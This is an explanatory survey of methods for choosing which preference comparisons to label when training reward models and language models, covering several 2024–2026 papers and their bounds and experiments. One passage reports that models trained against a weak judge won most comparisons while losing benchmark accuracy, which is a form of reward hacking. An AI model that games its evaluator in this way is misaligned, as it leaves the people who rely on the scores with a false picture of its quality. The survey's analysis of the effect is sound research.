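A model can be unsure which of two responses people will prefer because it has little data or because the responses are about equally good. More labels help in the first case but may be wasted in the second. Researchers disagree about how to treat close pairs, even when they start from the same method. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing pairs partly by how certain the model is about which response will win. *CoAct* (2026) describes their rule as picking the pairs with the lowest certainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) implements it by picking the pairs with the largest predicted gap, which is nearly the opposite.

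In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for asking about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their algorithm must predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. It estimates the gap between the two scores in each pair, with a margin of error. The numbers below are invented.

| | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Interval | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
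| **Pair 1** | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 to 3.50 | −0.50 |
| **Pair 2** | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 to 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **Pair 3** | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the estimated gap from the margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result, which is pair 2. Choosing the largest margin of error alone would select pair 1, whose winner is already clear, and choosing the smallest gap alone would select pair 3, where little uncertainty remains.

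The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on the margin of error. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs about 200 labels. The rule based on the margin of error needs about 10,000, because it keeps sampling all the pairs until the hardest one is settled.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a general bound on the number of labels. The hardest pair is the one with the largest ratio of squared uncertainty to squared gap. The main term of the bound is that ratio when labels are divided among the pairs to make it as small as possible, multiplied by logarithmic factors. They prove that no reliable method can improve on the ratio by more than a constant factor, which is about 1.2 if no true gap exceeds 2 and about 19 if none exceeds 5.

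The rest of the bound is much less useful because it includes a long warm-up stage. By the paper's formula, this stage takes about 6.5 million labels for 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps of up to 1 and a 5% chance of error. In simulations of that size, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with 75 warm-up labels.

They tested the greedy rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. With the same number of labels, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted unseen choices better than those trained using random selection or four other rules. They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models generally gave higher scores to the responses picked by the greedy rule's model, though some differences were within the margin of error.

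Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the results, and they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model. That question matters because predicting every winner requires the most labels for the closest pairs, where mistakes do the least harm. If two responses' rewards differ by 0.1, people prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, so a language model that learns to produce the other one is hardly worse.

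Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that pairs with a large difference in quality made better training data. Thirty open models wrote responses, and a selection rule chose one pair per prompt for an AI judge to label. Two new rules that aimed to pair a good response with a bad one gave better results than random pairs or standard dueling-bandit rules, including double Thompson sampling and InfoMax, which picks the most uncertain pair. With as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, the new rules matched or beat fixed rules for building datasets.

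Standard dueling bandits try to keep regret low by showing two good options. This is unnecessary when collecting labels to train a language model, because no customer has to use the bad response. However, the preferred response may often come from a stronger model, so some of the improvement could come from imitating that model.

### Choosing the prompt

Randomly chosen prompts can miss a rare kind of question that the language model answers badly. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, therefore choose the prompt before choosing the pair of responses. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt with the most uncertain comparison. It then pairs the response that has the highest predicted score with another that has a high score, high uncertainty or both. The scores come from a neural network, as in the neural dueling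 bandits described earlier.

Verma and colleagues measure success by the worst prompt, the one where the chosen response falls furthest short of the best. They state that this shortfall decreases in proportion to √(d/T), where T is the number of comparisons and d is the network's effective dimension. But the proof has a gap, because it requires the comparisons to provide information in every direction of the network's parameter space. It also requires the network to have far more parameters than there are comparisons, so some directions must have no data.

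Verma and colleagues tested Neural-ADB on three invented reward functions with simulated Bradley-Terry answers. On two of the three, it had a smaller worst-case shortfall than random selection and earlier active methods. They leave tests on language models to future work, so their results don't measure how many human labels the method would save there.

### AERO asks only when its reward models disagree

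Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, reduce the number of labels by letting the system answer the easier questions itself:

1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty reward models, which share most of one network, each vote for the best response.
3. The algorithm divides the prompts into a group with high disagreement and a group with low disagreement, using a new threshold for each batch.
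4. For a prompt with high disagreement, it takes the favourite of one randomly chosen reward model and the rival about which the 20 models disagree most. It asks an outside judge to compare them.
5. For a prompt with low disagreement, it takes the pair whose winner it can predict most confidently and supplies the label itself.

Unlike Zhao and Jun's rule, AERO discards close matches, roughly those with predicted win rates between 29% and 71%. The language model learns from all the labels, but the reward models learn only from the outside judge's labels, so they do not train on their own mistakes.

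The table shows how many outside labels each method used, with its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate in brackets. Online DPO compares two responses from the current language model without choosing them for how informative they are. SEA, an earlier active method, already supplies some of its own labels.

| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64,000 (12.9%) | 45,300 (14.2%) | 31,500 (15.3%) |
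| Llama 3.2 1B | 64,000 (8.8%) | 45,300 (11.5%) | 27,300 (11.7%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 38,400 (40.5%) | 27,300 (44.4%) | 18,300 (44.4%) |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA, with win rates at least as high. All the outside labels came from a reward model rather than people. The results for the 8B model come from a single run. At that size, there was no clear difference between AERO, online DPO and the starting model on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

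A control experiment supports the choice of prompts. When Singhal and colleagues sent the outside judge the same share of prompts, but chosen at random, the language model did worse for any given number of labels. The labels that AERO supplied itself were less reliable. Of 6,381 checked, 76% agreed with the outside judge.

The outside judge always gave the same answer to the same question, whereas people often change their minds. The test therefore doesn't show how well AERO works when answers are inconsistent, or whether discarding close matches helps in that case.

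Across three runs with the 1B model, AERO used about 93 more GPU-hours and 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO, or about three seconds of extra GPU time for each label saved. If people supplied the labels, this extra computation would be small compared with the labeling work it saved.

### How much of the saving comes from choosing?

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving. Their system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method trained on 200,000. But the standard method's responses all came from the starting model, before any training on preferences, so the tenfold saving includes the benefit of updating the language model as labels arrive.

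A fairer baseline for the selection rule is a version of the system that also updated continuously but picked two of the 16 responses at random. That version also did much better than the standard method. Choosing the pairs improved results further, but the paper shows this only in plots and doesn't report how many labels the selection rule saved on its own.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion under the standard method, a thousandfold saving. This projection extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they collected, so it is very speculative.

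The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, and trained on human choices. The same reward model judged the final results. It converted its scores into labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the system's assumption about preferences was exactly right.

Reward models can all make the same prediction and still be wrong about real preferences. For example, people may usually prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they compare each pair equally often, all 100 networks may learn to give the three responses equal scores. The networks would then wrongly predict that each comparison is 50–50, and because their predictions match, the algorithm would stop requesting labels for these pairs.

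### When random pairs work just as well

Oh and colleagues trained four small language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on pairs chosen either at random or by their version of Muldrew's rule. Both methods used the same number of labels, supplied by reward models or versions of GPT-5. Their version of the rule gave little or no improvement in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round of questions and training.

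They suggest that the language model's own responses already vary enough. They also suggest that modern models learn so much before this stage that preference training mainly adjusts their style, which almost any reasonable sample of comparisons can do. This is plausible, but they tested only one selection rule, which did not use disagreement among reward models. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against methods such as AERO.

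Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When it was trained to avoid harmful answers, training on random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 percentage points on average with two of the judges. Active selection kept the change below half a point. The averages for random pairs varied widely because only some runs collapsed.

Win rates alone would not have revealed such collapses. With a weak reward model as judge, some language models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting version while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. A method can therefore appear to save labels by training a model to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

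### Why staying close to a reference model can be enough

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves that the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Its greedy method finds the best policy according to the comparisons so far, without estimating uncertainty, and compares one response from that policy with one from the reference model.

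With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(η × reward),

where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. Every policy the method uses has this form, so no response can be more than e^(2η) times as likely under one of them as under another. Any response that the best policy would often produce must therefore already appear fairly often in the data.

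If the estimated reward of such a response is wrong, the error will soon show up in the answers. After t rounds, the average squared error is at most of order e^(2η)/t, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the regret of a round is at most η times that error. The total regret over T rounds is therefore at most of order η e^(2η) log T, ignoring a further logarithmic factor.

A comparable method that deliberately explores has a bound of order ηd, where d measures how often a new comparison can be hard to predict from earlier ones. For T = 10,000, the greedy bound is lower only if d exceeds about 70 at η = 1, about 3,700 at η = 3, and about 4 billion at η = 10.

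The greedy guarantee is strongest when training hardly changes the language model. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. At η = 1, the best policy produces a response with a reward of 1 only 0.27% of the time. At η = 10, it does so 96% of the time, but the greedy bound is then too large to be useful.

Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with three contexts, three options and numerical rewards. The greedy method had lower regret than deliberate exploration when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when it was weak. They did not test language models or pairwise comparisons.

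The theory also covers general preferences, including cyclic ones, with e^(3η) in place of e^(2η). Greedy sampling can therefore work without a reward model if the class of preference functions contains the true one.

The theorem does not rule out savings like AERO's, because the greedy method requests a label in every round, even when it could predict the answer. Under a strong penalty, an algorithm may not need to search for informative pairs, but it could still save labels by skipping comparisons whose outcomes it can already predict.
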